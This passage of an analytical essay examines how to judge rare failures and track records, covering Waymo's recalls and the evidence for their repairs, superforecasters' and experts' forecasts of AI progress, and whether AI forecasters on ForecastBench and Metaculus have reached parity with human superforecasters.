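Repairing a defect makes the failures it caused less relevant to the updated system. It also makes the old successes less relevant, because an update can add faults as well as remove them. An assessor who disregards those failures but still counts all the earlier miles needs a reason to think that the update changed nothing else that matters.

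The school-bus fault shows why, because it came from a software update. Older software had the same feature for making way for buses without causing this behaviour. The tens of millions of miles that Waymo's cars had driven before August 2025 were valid evidence about the older software, but since that software did not have the fault, nobody could have found it by studying those miles more closely.

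Waymo pools all its software releases in the 95% figure, reasoning that recent miles dominate the total anyway and that splitting the data would make the results less certain. This is reasonable for an average over several years, and makers of other safety technology do the same, but a bad release is slow to show up in crash figures. Three serious crashes in 271 million miles is about one every 90 million miles. If a release made them ten times as frequent, the fleet would still have only one every nine million miles, a distance it takes more than two weeks to drive, and a single crash could be bad luck.

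Waymo tests each software release and argues separately for its safety before approving it, rather than relying on the crash record. It also monitors particular behaviours on the road, which is how it found the school-bus fault within weeks. The fault had caused no crashes, so it could not have shown up in the crash figures.

The school-bus filing and the June freeway filing both describe a car that had two reasonable aims and prioritized the wrong one. The car should avoid obstructing a school bus, but not by driving past its stop arm, and it should avoid freeway hazards, but not by moving into a closed lane. Testing each aim alone could easily miss this kind of fault, and changing how the car weighs the aims may cause problems in other situations.

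Evidence that the repair works has to be gathered almost from scratch. To show with 95% confidence that the updated cars wrongly pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a failure. A large fleet could reach that number in about a school term if it records every encounter. After a failure, Waymo would have to restart the count or accept a less strict target. The June freeway update did not achieve a comparable run without failures, as at least eleven new events occurred within five months.

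### Whether rare failures outweigh the lower injury rate

Waymo's cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, including 87 fewer with injured pedestrians, so it would be wrong to conclude from these incidents that the cars are dangerous. News reports don't cover the people who escaped injury, but a video of a robotaxi dodging the highway patrol spreads widely. Waymo also cites a study by the research organization RAND, which found that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting until they are much safer.

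At the autumn's pace, Waymo's cars would enter closed lanes about 100 times a year. Even at the highest collision rate consistent with the eleven events, that would mean 24 collisions a year, not all of them serious. At its mileage in early 2026, Waymo's safety advantage on surface streets prevents roughly 40 serious-injury crashes a year. So even under the most pessimistic assumption, the cars would probably still do more good than harm, though a single crash into a road crew could injure several people.

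It would also be unfair to compare the failures with perfect driving, because people drive into construction zones and pass stopped school buses too. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass those buses before it decided on the 2025 recall. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers in each type of situation, and publishing the results in as much detail as the crash figures, would be more useful than adding another 100 million miles to the total.

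But people can keep the benefit without accepting the failures. The 95% figure comes from surface streets, where Waymo's record was long and good, and California's order let the cars keep driving there. The state withdrew permission only for freeways, where the record was short and bad. The downside is that some people who would have taken a robotaxi on the freeway will drive themselves, and we can't tell from Waymo's figures whether that is more dangerous.

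The blackout is harder to weigh this way because its harm depends on the size of the fleet. Claims Journal notes that Waymo reportedly plans to grow to 20,000 cars. If the rate of injury crashes per mile stays the same, a larger fleet that replaces human driving prevents more injury crashes. But a failure shared across the fleet would also leave several times as many cars standing in the road, while the number of streets and fire engines would stay the same.

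### Pausing for floods

Waymo had earlier placed narrower restrictions on its cars because of floods. On 20 April 2026, an empty car encountered an impassable flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. Waymo changed its operations the same day and later recalled 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA describes the fault as software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads.

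Waymo paused its service when floods came in November 2026. It did not treat the cars' millions of good miles on dry roads as evidence about flooded ones, and it did not need to give up dry roads. Waymo stopped trusting the cars in one type of condition, as California did with freeways, but only after a repair had failed.

In Austin, Waymo refused a similar restriction when the school district asked it to stop operating during the hours when buses carry students. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo disagreed with the district about the risk and believed its fixes were sufficient. Cost may have played a part, because school buses run twice a day for most of the year, at hours when many people travel, whereas floods are rare and few people want a taxi during one. Violations continued into January, so the district's request looks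 better in hindsight than Waymo's confidence.

A pause also works only if the operator learns of the condition in time. Forecasters usually warn of floods, and road agencies plan many lane closures in advance, which is why the June freeway update came with a better way to track planned construction. A blackout comes without warning, though the operator could hold back cars that have not yet set out once the first few signals go dark. When a patrol car starts to slow traffic on Highway 280, the robotaxi behind it has a few seconds' warning at most.

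## Superforecasters predicting AI progress

Waymo learned within weeks that its cars were passing stopped school buses, but someone who predicts what AI will be able to do in 2030 may have to wait until then to find out if they were right. People who need to judge the prediction sooner usually look at how well the forecaster did on earlier questions. Superforecasters do very well by that standard, having earned the name with top scores in tournaments about world politics. But in 2022 a group of them made predictions about AI that turned out to be less accurate than experts' predictions.

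### A record in world politics

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. Each year it named the best 2% superforecasters and put them into elite teams (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014).

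IARPA chose the questions, which included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012 and whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through January 2012. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) report in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that the 199 questions of the first two years stayed open for an average of 109 days and a maximum of 418. Kokotajlo (2019) writes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that the organizers picked questions where a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, so nobody could reach the top just by predicting near-certain outcomes.

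The tournament used the original version of the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer. On a yes-or-no question, that gives

Brier score = 2 × (probability − outcome)²

This score is double the version in the first section, so it runs from 0 to 2. A forecaster who gives 75% to something that then happens scores 2 × 0.25² = 0.125, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.5. Spreading the probability evenly over the answers would have scored 0.53 on the tournament's questions, some of which had more than two answers. The average participant scored 0.30, and the best superforecaster of the second year scored 0.14. A forecaster who was about 92% sure of every answer, and right 92% of the time, would also score about 0.14.

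The project's best forecasters mostly kept their lead, although some experts whom its leaders consulted before the results came in had expected the lucky ones to soon fall back towards the average. Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions and tracked them through the rest. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart, on average, for two years. People who did well on one region or one length of question also tended to do well on others. According to Kokotajlo, roughly 70% of the top 2% made it into the top 2% again the next year. Only about 2% of them would have done so if they had owed their places to luck.

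Some of that persistence came from the elite teams. In the same tournament, ordinary forecasters randomly assigned to teams were more accurate than those who worked alone. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". Their skill carried over to new questions of the same general kind.

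There is less reason to expect superforecasters' accuracy to carry over to every kind of question. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes finding superforecasters by starting with thousands of people, asking at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2%. The paper points out that this method doesn't work for questions that take many years to resolve. The resulting track record contains almost no evidence about such questions, and Kokotajlo notes that even geopolitical events become much harder to predict five or more years out.

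According to a summary on the blog Entropic Thoughts, a 2021 paper by Satopää, Tetlock and two colleagues found that most known ways of improving forecasts work by reducing noise, the random scatter in people's probabilities. Superforecasters showed the same kinds of improvement as ordinary teams, to a greater degree. Reducing noise should help on any subject, but it doesn't correct errors that are in the same direction on every question, such as underestimating a trend.

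### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to answer 172 questions about threats to humanity. Some questions would be settled within two years, while others extended to 2100. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and for persuading one another, though few changed their minds.

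The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

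The two groups did not predict AI progress equally well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four results that later occurred. Three are language model scores on benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

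| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Someone who knew only the overall accuracy of the two groups would have had no reason to prefer the experts on AI.

### How much the four outcomes prove

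The ratios in the table are likelihood ratios. Each one is the probability the experts gave to what happened, divided by the probability the superforecasters gave to it. Bayes' rule tells us how to use them:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios to get 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7, or about 65 (using the unrounded figures). A reader who started with odds of 10 to 1 that the superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting AI progress would then favor the experts by 6.5 to 1.

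But all four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved between 2022 and 2025, so they were not independent. Anyone who misjudged that trend would probably miss all four, and multiplying the ratios counts the same mistake several times.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose everyone agrees that each of four results has an 80% chance if AI progress is fast and a 2% chance if it is slow. They disagree only about the chance of fast progress, which superforecasters put at 10% and experts at 25%. Superforecasters then give any single result a 9.8% chance and experts give it 21.5%, a ratio of 2.2. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives 23 to 1. The correct ratio is 25% to 10%, or 2.5 to 1, because four successes are almost impossible if progress is slow.

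For the real forecasts, if the four outcomes were as closely linked as the stated probabilities permit, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, olympiad gold. The ratio would then be 8.6% to 2.3%, or 3.7 to 1 against the superforecasters. The reader who started at 10 to 1 in their favor would still prefer them, at 2.7 to 1. The true ratio is probably much closer to 4 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

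A likelihood ratio also compares two forecasters without showing whether either was accurate. Multiplying the ratios in the same naive way would favour someone who had given each outcome a 60% chance over the experts by another 65 to 1. If the outcomes are treated as four yes-or-no questions, a coin flip would have scored better than either group.

The experts' advantage may also be partly due to which experts signed up. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), a reader quotes the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement take rapid AI progress seriously, so another panel with equally good credentials might not have had the same advantage.

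### Slow fields and fast fields

On the climate questions, by contrast, both groups were far too optimistic, but the superforecasters were closer. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air, the median forecasts for 2024 were 0.32 million tonnes a year from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

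One explanation for both results is that superforecasters expect less change than experts do. This makes their forecasts more accurate in slow-moving fields than in fast-moving ones. It would also have helped them in the IARPA tournament if most governments and borders were still in place a few months later, as seems likely.

A comparison with two mechanical rules supports part of this. One rule predicted no change, and the other extended the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual forecasters beat neither. The crowd's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. The institute attributes these results to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that kept drifting as before.

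When big changes are rare, a forecaster who always gives them a low probability can have the better overall record while doing badly on the questions that matter most. In an invented example, four of 38 yes-or-no questions end in a big change. One forecaster gives change a 5% chance every time, and another gives it 20%. On the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 1 and where lower is better, the 5% forecaster averages 0.097 and the 20% forecaster 0.103. On the four changes alone, they score 0.90 and 0.64.

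*Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (Alexander, 2022) gives extreme examples of people who have strong track records but provide no useful information. A security guard hears noises at night, and they are almost always the wind. He stops checking and is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it would be just as accurate. A futurist who dismisses every predicted upheaval has the best record of anyone, but a rock reading "NOTHING EVER CHANGES OR IS INTERESTING" could replace him. The essay also warns that when several experts rely on the same rule, their agreement can look like independent confirmation. This may be true of superforecasters who agree that AI will progress slowly.

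A reply, *Rock is Strong*, objects that the futurist would not have the best score if anyone kept count, because the Brier score of a forecaster who gives every change a probability near zero would "explode" as soon as one happened. Logarithmic scores can do this because their penalty for a miss has no upper limit, but the Brier score caps the penalty. If one question in 20 ends in change, a forecaster who always answers 0% has an average Brier score of 0.050, only slightly worse than the 0.0475 of one who always answers 5%, the correct rate.

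The reply's better point is that "nothing ever changes" often doesn't translate into a definite forecast. For AI benchmarks, it could mean that scores will stay where they are or that they will keep rising at the usual rate. In a fast-moving field, the first forecast is bound to be wrong, while the second is wrong only if the trend changes.

Still, the superforecasters did not simply predict no change, though individually they were no more accurate than a rule that did, even with all their research. A habit of expecting little change also can't explain why both superforecasters and experts erred in the same direction each time, too low on AI and too high on climate technology. Both groups seem instead to have started from a rough idea of how fast technology usually moves and adjusted it too little for the field in question, with the superforecasters starting from a slower pace. This is a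 guess based on a handful of questions. The evidence would fit equally well if the superforecasters had no special habit and the experts were too hopeful about every technology.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

One purpose of the tournament was to find out whose views on humanity's long-term future deserve more trust. In 2022 the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about the risk from AI. Accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had close to zero correlation with views on each of the long-run risks, so it gave little reason to trust one side over the other.

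This doesn't settle the disagreement. The experts' better results on AI don't necessarily make their extinction estimates more reliable, because predicting a test score three years ahead and predicting a catastrophe within 78 years require different knowledge. For much the same reason, the superforecasters' record in geopolitics doesn't necessarily make their extinction estimates more reliable either.

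For questions that nobody can score yet, Atanasov and Himmelstein describe "intersubjective" measures, which compare a person's forecasts with other people's forecasts instead of with the outcome. In the tournament, the people who best predicted other participants' views gave lower estimates of risk, according to the institute's 2023 announcement. That is some evidence for the lower estimates if the crowd is usually right. On AI progress, though, the whole crowd was wrong in the same direction, and someone who predicted its views perfectly would have shared the mistake.

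The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

An earlier set of AI forecasts showed why a pooled record misleads. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The site's combined forecasts showed no bias overall, because underestimates of progress on benchmarks cancelled out overestimates of the growth of computing power and the number of research papers.

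Forecasts of AI are sometimes accurate. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted the values of several measures at the end of 2025. The newsletter AI Digest had recruited most of them, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (later 24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
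| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 (later 0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% (later 71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

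(The later scores are those of a new OpenAI model, o3, or came out around the same time, and some respondents answered before the survey included them.)

The median forecasts were very accurate on two benchmarks, somewhat high on one and too low on two. Forecasts outside the benchmarks were far off. Many respondents had expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Respondents also expected public concern about technology to rise much more than it did.

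This was an easier task than the one in 2022. The respondents were forecasting about one year ahead instead of three, and they could start from recent scores that already showed rapid progress. Their general expectation of fast change may also have helped, because change was fast. However, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, too, forecasters' long-run views were only weakly related to their short-run accuracy.

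Other forecasters kept underestimating AI through 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with outcomes. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel predicted. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd's forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was also well above average, but AI had reached 53% a year before that. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

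AI researchers also underestimated progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

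Todd's account of the errors shows that even extending a trend requires judgement. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd also treated equal percentage-point gains in benchmark scores as equal steps, whereas on a logarithmic curve a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. After correcting both mistakes at the end of 2025, Todd made more accurate forecasts.

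Expecting little change still produced accurate forecasts about the wider economy. Most forecasters had predicted that AI would have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. A superforecaster can therefore have a poor record on AI benchmarks, having underestimated progress, and a good record on AI's effect on jobs.

### Trusting someone for one bold success

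Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that when most forecasters have been too cautious, it can be a mistake to turn to whoever made the boldest correct prediction. They use a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data from the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasts to show that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgement. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains why. Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a signal predict them often and are therefore more likely to have predicted one that occurs.

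Suppose half of all forecasters are careful and half are rash, and that an extreme event happens in 5% of years. Careful forecasters predict such an event in 1% of years and are right 40% of the time, so they make a correct prediction in 0.4% of years. Rash forecasters predict such an event in 30% of years and are right 6% of the time, so they make a correct prediction in 1.8% of years. Someone who has just predicted an extreme event correctly is therefore rash with a probability of 1.8 / (1.8 + 0.4), or 82%, and their next prediction of one has only a 12% chance of coming true. False alarms rarely make the news, so people who hear about the correct prediction may not know how many others failed.

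Superforecasters are much less exposed to this problem, because they earned their rank on a hundred or more questions, with misses counted as well as hits. The experts in the 2022 tournament don't fit the pattern either, because giving AI only an 8.6% chance of winning olympiad gold was not a bold prediction.

Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy". By Denrell and Fang's argument, that success is weak evidence about Schmidt's next prediction unless the ones that failed are also counted. Todd's finding about the leaders of AI companies as a group is more useful. They were somewhat too optimistic, and when they said something would happen in six months, assuming six to 18 months worked fairly well. A listener can correct for this bias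 as long as it stays steady.

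## AI forecasters on familiar and unfamiliar questions

By mid-2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters on the kinds of questions used in forecasting tournaments. Most of the questions with known answers took months or less to settle. But people also want to know what effects a new policy would have, or what the world will look like in 2040.

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that leads it through a research routine. The model splits up the question, searches the web, reads what it finds and estimates a probability. Many systems do this several times, or with several models, and combine the results. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the US rate of respiratory infections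 would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8 and estimated a 7% chance, citing 212 sources. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The three forecasts are close to each other, but nobody can check them against the outcome until 2040.

### How ForecastBench keeps score

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, and come from four prediction platforms. The other half are dataset questions, such as whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average, and a program generates them from regularly updated figures. Karger, Chen and colleagues (*ForecastBench*, 2024) designed each dataset question to be asked for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

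The human comparison comes from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Today's AI systems answer different questions, so their Brier scores are not directly comparable with the humans'. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe a correction:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − difficulty of the question

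For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market's price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 70%, a forecaster said 80%, and the event happened, the adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the difficulty, or 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates difficulty from how well various forecasters did on them.

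### The parity finding

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Tests for a difference in accuracy between each system and the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi and 0.14 to 0.16 for the others. Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgement about one-off events.

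Two forecasters can be indistinguishable because they are equally good or because there is too little data to separate them. The superforecasters' market score rests on only 57 resolved questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated 95% confidence intervals for the adjusted market scores:

- Cassi: −0.0220 (−0.0403 to −0.0055)
- Superforecasters: −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016)

Since the two answered different questions, we can treat their errors as roughly independent. The gap is 0.005 in Cassi's favour, with an interval from about 0.029 in its favour to 0.020 against it. By comparison, the overall score improved by 0.03 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which came out nearly two years later. The market data are therefore compatible with a substantial lead for either side. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that the intervals overlap a lot and are more consistent with parity than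 with an AI lead.

### Fresh human opponents

Metaculus, another forecasting site, recruits professional forecasters to compete on some of the same questions as the bots each season. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one and does the same for the ten best bots. Metaculus says that for the spring 2026 season it chose those bots by their results on questions the professionals did not answer, so a bot's luck in qualifying couldn't inflate its team's score. It also hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

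Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won the summer round by 0.26 points per question. The table gives the bot team's score for each season that had a comparison. A score of zero would be a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
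| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last interval comes from the p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of 0.26 points or more 93.5% of the time, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The summer result is therefore less precise than the spring one, and the teams could still differ by several points. The improvement since mid-2025 is much too large to be due to chance.

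Individual professionals did somewhat better than individual bots, taking the top four places in the summer and six of the top ten. A bot team's score also depends heavily on which bots are chosen, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to anyone. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans.

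### Good Judgment's objections

The sharpest criticism of the parity finding comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses. The company would lose customers if AI could forecast as well for a few dollars, so its arguments need checking, but several of them hold up.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that ForecastBench compares constantly improving AI systems with a human record frozen in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to their usual method. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that about eight people answered each question, while even a basic client order gets at least 16 forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its comparison is an extrapolation that grows less reliable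 with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The frozen baseline has already caused confusion. In April, Good Judgment pointed out that superforecasters led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. By August the superforecasters were at 75.6 and Cassi was at 76.6. Dominus found that the humans' index had fallen only because the pool of questions had become harder, which changes how adjusted scores convert to the index. Their adjusted score was still −0.0173. When Dominus corrected for the humans' particular mix of market questions, that score moved only to −0.0179.

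So the difficulty adjustment seems to work reasonably well on the market half, but it can't show how a team of superforecasters would do now, perhaps with their own AI tools. Metaculus's results are better evidence on that because its professionals' forecasts are recent, and these results also point to near-parity. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's earlier finding that professionals led "by a large margin", but the results of the 2026 seasons supersede that finding. Good Judgment also says that AI has not matched superforecasters in its client work, though it calls this a small sample and gives no figures.

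The humans used to have an advantage because a single model was compared with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than its individual members. A reader objected to this when the Forecasting Research Institute posted its October 2025 results on a discussion forum. The problem matters less for Cassi, which combines several models.

Good Judgment's point about short time spans is harder to answer. The first ForecastBench round was in July 2024, so its three-year questions resolve in July 2027 and its ten-year questions in July 2034. Three of the eight time spans have produced no results yet, for people or machines. According to Dominus, about half of the market questions are also nearly settled when forecasters see them, with prices already within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

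The questions also cover an odd mix of subjects. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes the use of questions about chess ratings in ForecastBench and podcast rankings in Metaculus's contests. Half of ForecastBench's original question bank came from a single database of political violence and protests, but Karger and colleagues drew equal numbers of questions from each source, so that database supplied a smaller share of the test.

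### Copying the price

In the main ForecastBench contest, each market question comes with the market's price from about ten days before the deadline, so a bot can do well by repeating that price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and that it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted every market price unchanged would have scored 70.93 on the August index. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better. ForecastBench also runs its own basic models with and without the price. Without it, they scored 51.5, barely above the 50 they would have got by always answering 50%. With it, they scored 68.1, still less than they would have got by copying the price.

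Dominus's main claim is that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they were shown, and that none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. The first part is overstated because the test uses adjusted scores, which compare each forecast with the price on the due date. That price is ten days newer than the one in the prompt and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084.

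Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating that fresher price. When each is tested alone, its interval is entirely on the winning side of zero. Dominus argues that testing only these two is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument holds for the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices. But the institute singled out Cassi because it was at the top of the same leaderboard, and the best of several hundred entries was probably lucky as well as good. Still, Cassi's score of 76.6 is well above what copying either price would score, so copying alone doesn't explain it.

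Good Judgment sees the same dependence on markets in a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions. An AI system did about as well as the market and, according to its own explanation, had relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. Good Judgment presents this as superior judgement, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% improved the Brier score by only 0.006. If the Federal Reserve had not cut rates, the higher forecast would have worsened the score by 0.15.

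A market price summarizes what many people already think. A company asking whether its new product will sell has no such price to give the bot, so a bot's score on market questions when it was shown the prices is weak evidence of how well it will answer the company's question. Metaculus's results are more relevant because the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts, though they could still look up similar questions on betting sites.

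### Why tests on past events flatter a model

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so developers often test forecasters on past events, asking the model to predict them as if it were still, say, 2024. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways the answer can leak to the model.

The first problem is that a question can logically give away its own answer. Suppose a time traveller from 2035 asks whether we will find alien life before 2040, and can already mark our prediction. The answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. Paleka and colleagues found such giveaways in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test and at least 10% in another.

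Search is the second source of leaks. Search engines let users restrict results to pages from before a given date, but the dates are often wrong. One page supposedly from January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Even correctly dated pages can hint at later events, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 showed the city's virology institute near the top, although the institute became famous later, during the pandemic.

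The third is the model's training. Developers state a cutoff date for a model's training data, but the data may include some later events. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the correct date of a summit in mid-November when the prompt gave its cutoff as November, though Paleka and colleagues concede that it could have guessed. Instructing a model to ignore what it learned in training does not work well either, according to research that Metaculus cites in its 2026 review of AI forecasting.

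ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid all three leaks by asking only about the future, so the parity finding does not depend on tests of this kind, though earlier claims did. *AIA Forecaster* reported a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for superforecasters, on questions that had already resolved, and acknowledged leaks in 1.65% of search results. Its live test had 64 questions, too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

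### Measuring how skill decays

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, takes parity on traditional questions as given and asks how this success decays as the questions become less traditional. A higher error on the new questions would not be enough to show decay, since they may simply be harder for everyone. The measurement needs a reference, such as superforecasters or a simple rule, that faces both kinds:

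decay = (AI's error − reference's error, on new questions) − (AI's error − reference's error, on familiar questions)

Conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election, are the unfamiliar kind closest to ordinary forecasting questions. They can be scored only if the condition comes true. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new benchmark. Companies already sell such forecasts. In *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, FutureSearch advertises that its system forecasts what happens with and without the condition together so that the two forecasts stay coherent, but coherent forecasts can still be wrong.

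A good experiment would give AI systems and superforecasters the same outcomes in both forms, "Will B happen?" and "If A happens, will B happen?", and score the cases where A happened. It would need many questions, because if each condition has a 10% chance, a thousand questions yield only about a hundred scores. Karger and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking AI systems for the probability of each combination of outcomes for two events. These forecasts can be scored whether or not A happens, and the conditional probability follows as P(A and B) / P(A). They didn't give these questions to the human forecasters, whose time was expensive, so the AI systems' results can't be compared with human ones.

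### Causal questions

A conditional forecast doesn't show what causes what. Alexander points out that a bad economy could help the Democrats win and then continue. A Democratic victory would then be a sign of a bad economy but not its cause. Someone choosing a policy needs to know what each option would cause, but we only see the outcome of the policy that was chosen. Randomized trials are an exception, though few political decisions come with one. In a trial, a forecaster can predict the difference between the treated and untreated groups before the results come out, and anyone can then score the prediction.

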